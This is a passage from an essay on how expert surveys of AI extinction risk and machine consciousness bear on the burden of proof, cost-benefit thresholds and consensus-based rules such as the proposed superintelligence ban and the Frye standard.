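break-even risk = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × loss)

The break-even risk for the $5 trillion restriction is about 1.5%, so the official can look for evidence on whether the actual risk is above or below that. For the $100 million programme, the break-even risk is about 1 in 3.4 million. If the college graduates' lower answer is right, even this cheap programme costs too much. Cheap measures therefore pass at every estimate only if we exclude the estimates obtained by changing the response format, and nobody has shown which format is better.

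The dollar figures are very rough. They are based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk, but at 25% the calculation assumes that the average American would pay $250,000 to bring the danger down to 22.5%, which most people could not afford. The calculation also leaves out people in other countries and people not yet born, and counting them would raise the limit enormously. Some people treat the loss of all future generations as close to infinite, in which case even the smallest risk would justify almost any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. They are right that governments shouldn't reason this way, but the table doesn't depend on such reasoning because it counts only living Americans.

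Their objection to large restrictions is stronger against the other number in the formula, the tenth of the risk that the restriction is assumed to remove. The main surveys collect estimates of how big the danger is, not of how much a particular law would reduce it. If the $5 trillion restriction removed a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, its break-even risk would be 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If they are right, a high estimate of the danger is a reason to oppose the restriction. But their claim is also a forecast about AI, and it needs as much support as the forecasts they reject.

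### Two kinds of burden

Arguments about AI often depend on who has to prove what. The side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence stays inconclusive. People apply the term both to deciding what to believe and to deciding what to do.

Someone who makes a surprising claim normally has to support it before others accept it. If she can't, they go on believing what they believed before. Deciding what to do is different, because people must do something even while the evidence is inconclusive, and one mistake may be much worse than the other. A jury that acquits a man hasn't found that he is innocent. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this gives the level of certainty a jury needs:

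act if p ÷ (1 − p) > harm of acting wrongly ÷ harm of failing to act

If convicting an innocent person is 10 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or 91%. For a safety measure, failing to act may be the worse mistake. If ignoring a real danger would be 99 times as bad as taking a needless precaution, people should take the precaution whenever the danger is more than 1% likely, even if they believe it probably isn't real.

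A survey of experts can help estimate p, but not the size of the two harms, because how bad it is to restrict a company or expose a population to danger depends on values and rights. Experts may weigh these differently from other people. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of AI researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier survey. Some of that gap may come from what researchers know, and some from how much they value what AI offers them.

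### Four arguments with a missing premise

The arguments below use expert opinion to assign the burden of proof. Each needs the premise in the last column, which people usually leave out.

| Conclusion | What experts are said to think | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must prove that AI is safe | Many see a 10% risk of extinction | Nobody may put others in that much danger without their consent |
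| Regulators must wait | They have not agreed | A government may not restrict people for reasons that some reasonable people reject |
| Those who believe in machine consciousness must prove it | Most doubt it | Needless care for machines would be worse than neglecting some that can suffer |
| We must take precautions for machines | A serious minority accepts it | Neglecting machines that can suffer would be worse than needless care |

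Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin made a well-known version of the argument for requiring proof of safety in the *New York Times* in March 2023. They wrote that half of the more than 700 AI researchers in a survey put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at 10% or more. They asked readers whether they would board a plane if half of its engineers said it had a 10% chance of crashing. They also noted that drug companies must test new medicines before selling them.

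Their 10% figure came from the 2022 AI Impacts question about losing control of AI, and the broader question had a median of 5%. Using the lower figure hardly affects the argument, because nobody would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, or even one with the superforecasters' 0.38%, about one flight in 260. The comparison persuades people because they think passengers have a right not to be put in such danger, and that right doesn't depend on whether the risk is 10% or 0.38%. The figure would matter if it were one in 30 million, a risk people accept every time they fly.

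The comparison also makes the downside of caution look small. A passenger who stays home only misses a trip, but a society that delays AI may lose medical treatments that would have saved lives. Aircraft engineers also know how to show that a plane is safe. If nobody can yet show this for an advanced AI system, requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban. A ban may be justified, but its supporters should defend it as a ban and acknowledge all its drawbacks.

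If experts may never agree about extinction, requiring regulators to wait for agreement amounts to deciding not to regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to arguing for such a requirement, though they would allow many policies in the meantime. They say the burden of evidence is asymmetric because governments would use high estimates to justify restricting people's freedom, so those who want restrictions must defend their numbers.

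Whether that is fair depends on what counts as a restriction of freedom. A person who thinks AI may kill her can say that her government is making her live with a risk because it believes AI is safe enough, a belief she reasonably rejects. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government needs a better justification for forbidding something than for allowing it. Many people would accept that for publishing a book, but few would for opening a nuclear power station. The disagreement is about whether AI is more like the book or the power station, and a survey of experts won't resolve it.

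In June 2022, Google gave a version of the argument against machine consciousness after its engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient. A spokesman said there was no evidence for this and plenty against it. He added that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA, and that the company knew of nobody else who had made such claims.

This is a reasonable reply to Lemoine's claim. LaMDA had learned to write like people who have feelings, so its statements that it had feelings were weak evidence, and Lemoine was the one making the surprising claim. The colleagues' silence adds little evidence, since they would probably have doubted LaMDA's consciousness even if it had been conscious. But the reply doesn't show what Google should have done. If the company could have kept a copy of LaMDA for a few dollars a month, a very small chance that deleting it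 would harm someone might have justified the expense, though it would not have justified giving LaMDA legal rights.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues the opposite in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He thinks people should consider precautions for any being that might realistically be sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. They needn't wait for most experts to be convinced, as long as the possibility falls within what he calls the zone of reasonable disagreement.

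This is compatible with most experts doubting that machines are conscious. Both sides can cite the AI researchers' median estimate of 1% for 2024. A company can truthfully report that most of the researchers thought a conscious system very unlikely, and an advocate can reply, also truthfully, that people take precautions against much smaller risks. The two may agree about the probability and disagree only about which mistake would be worse.

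### Rules that wait for experts to agree

Some proposals make expert opinion part of the rule. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, along with strong public support. In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023), the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people have a duty to consider the interests of any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, which they set at one in a thousand. American courts have for a century used a rule that scientific evidence needs "general acceptance" among experts.

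To apply any of these rules, someone has to measure agreement, choose whose agreement counts and decide how much is enough.

| Rule | Who measures | Among whom | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on superintelligence | Not stated | Scientists, with no field named | "Broad" consensus |
| Birch | Expert advisers, with citizens' panels choosing the precautions | Experts who respond reasonably to the evidence | No minimum share |
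| Sebo and Long | Whoever applies the rule | Nobody, since it uses a probability | 0.1% |
| General acceptance | A judge | The field that the method belongs to | "General" acceptance |

A short public statement can leave out these details, but a law based on it would need them. Suppose legislators decided that a broad consensus exists when nine in ten AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. In 2023 only 42% did, so the ban would stay. But the legislators would also have to choose a response format. If AI researchers react to a "1 in X" question as the college graduates did, most answers could drop below 5% and the ban could end without AI having become any safer.

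Low response rates would be a problem too. If only 15% replied, as in 2023, even a unanimous answer couldn't show what nine in ten of the whole list thought. Respondents would also have a new reason to misreport their views if the result decided whether their company could release a product, or whether a technology they feared stayed illegal. Companies could even change the sampling frame by encouraging their staff to publish more.

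Supporters of the statement could say they meant a consensus in the research, not a poll. Experts could write an assessment of that research, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate research. That would be a better test than a survey, because readers could examine the reasons. Somebody would still have to appoint the authors and decide how many dissenters could block a conclusion. If one in ten could, the ban might last as long as a determined minority wanted. That may be acceptable to people who think superintelligence could kill everyone, but not to those who expect it to cure diseases.

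Under Birch's rule, a view can justify precautions even if only a small minority holds it, but not if it ignores the evidence, however popular it is. He sensibly has experts judge what is possible and panels of ordinary citizens judge which precautions are proportionate. The remaining difficulty is deciding which views count as reasonable. If integrated information theory does, for example, then simple grids of logic gates might need protection, and the experts who would advise on whether it does are the ones who quarrelled over calling it pseudoscience.

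Sebo and Long's rule sets a threshold of 0.1%, and several published estimates are well above it. The AI researchers' median for 2024 was 1%, and the Digital Consciousness Model's estimate for that year's language models was 8%. Passing the threshold has modest consequences, because considering a being's interests doesn't mean giving them the same weight as a person's.

However, the threshold lies in the range where the response format matters most, so a typed answer of 1% may not show that a respondent's real estimate is above 0.1%. The model's result can also fall below the threshold, because a person who started at 0.2% would end just under it after accepting all of the evidence.

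Courts have the longest experience with a rule of this kind. James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted an expert to testify that he had passed an early lie-detector test. In 1923 an appeals court upheld the trial judge's refusal because the test had not yet gained general acceptance in its field. Judges applying this rule have to decide which field that is, and the choice can settle the case. In 1958 a California court admitted a test for narcotics use because the specialists who would be expected to know the test accepted it, even though the prosecution's own witnesses conceded that most doctors were unfamiliar with it. A ban on superintelligence could similarly depend on whether "scientists" meant everyone who publishes on AI or only those who study its dangers.

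A court can be strict about evidence because a trial goes on without whatever is excluded, as Frye's did before he was convicted. It also has to reach a verdict, so it can't wait for the experts to agree. In 1993 the US Supreme Court dropped general acceptance as a requirement in federal courts, although some states, including New York, still use it. Federal judges now weigh it with other considerations, including whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and its known error rate.
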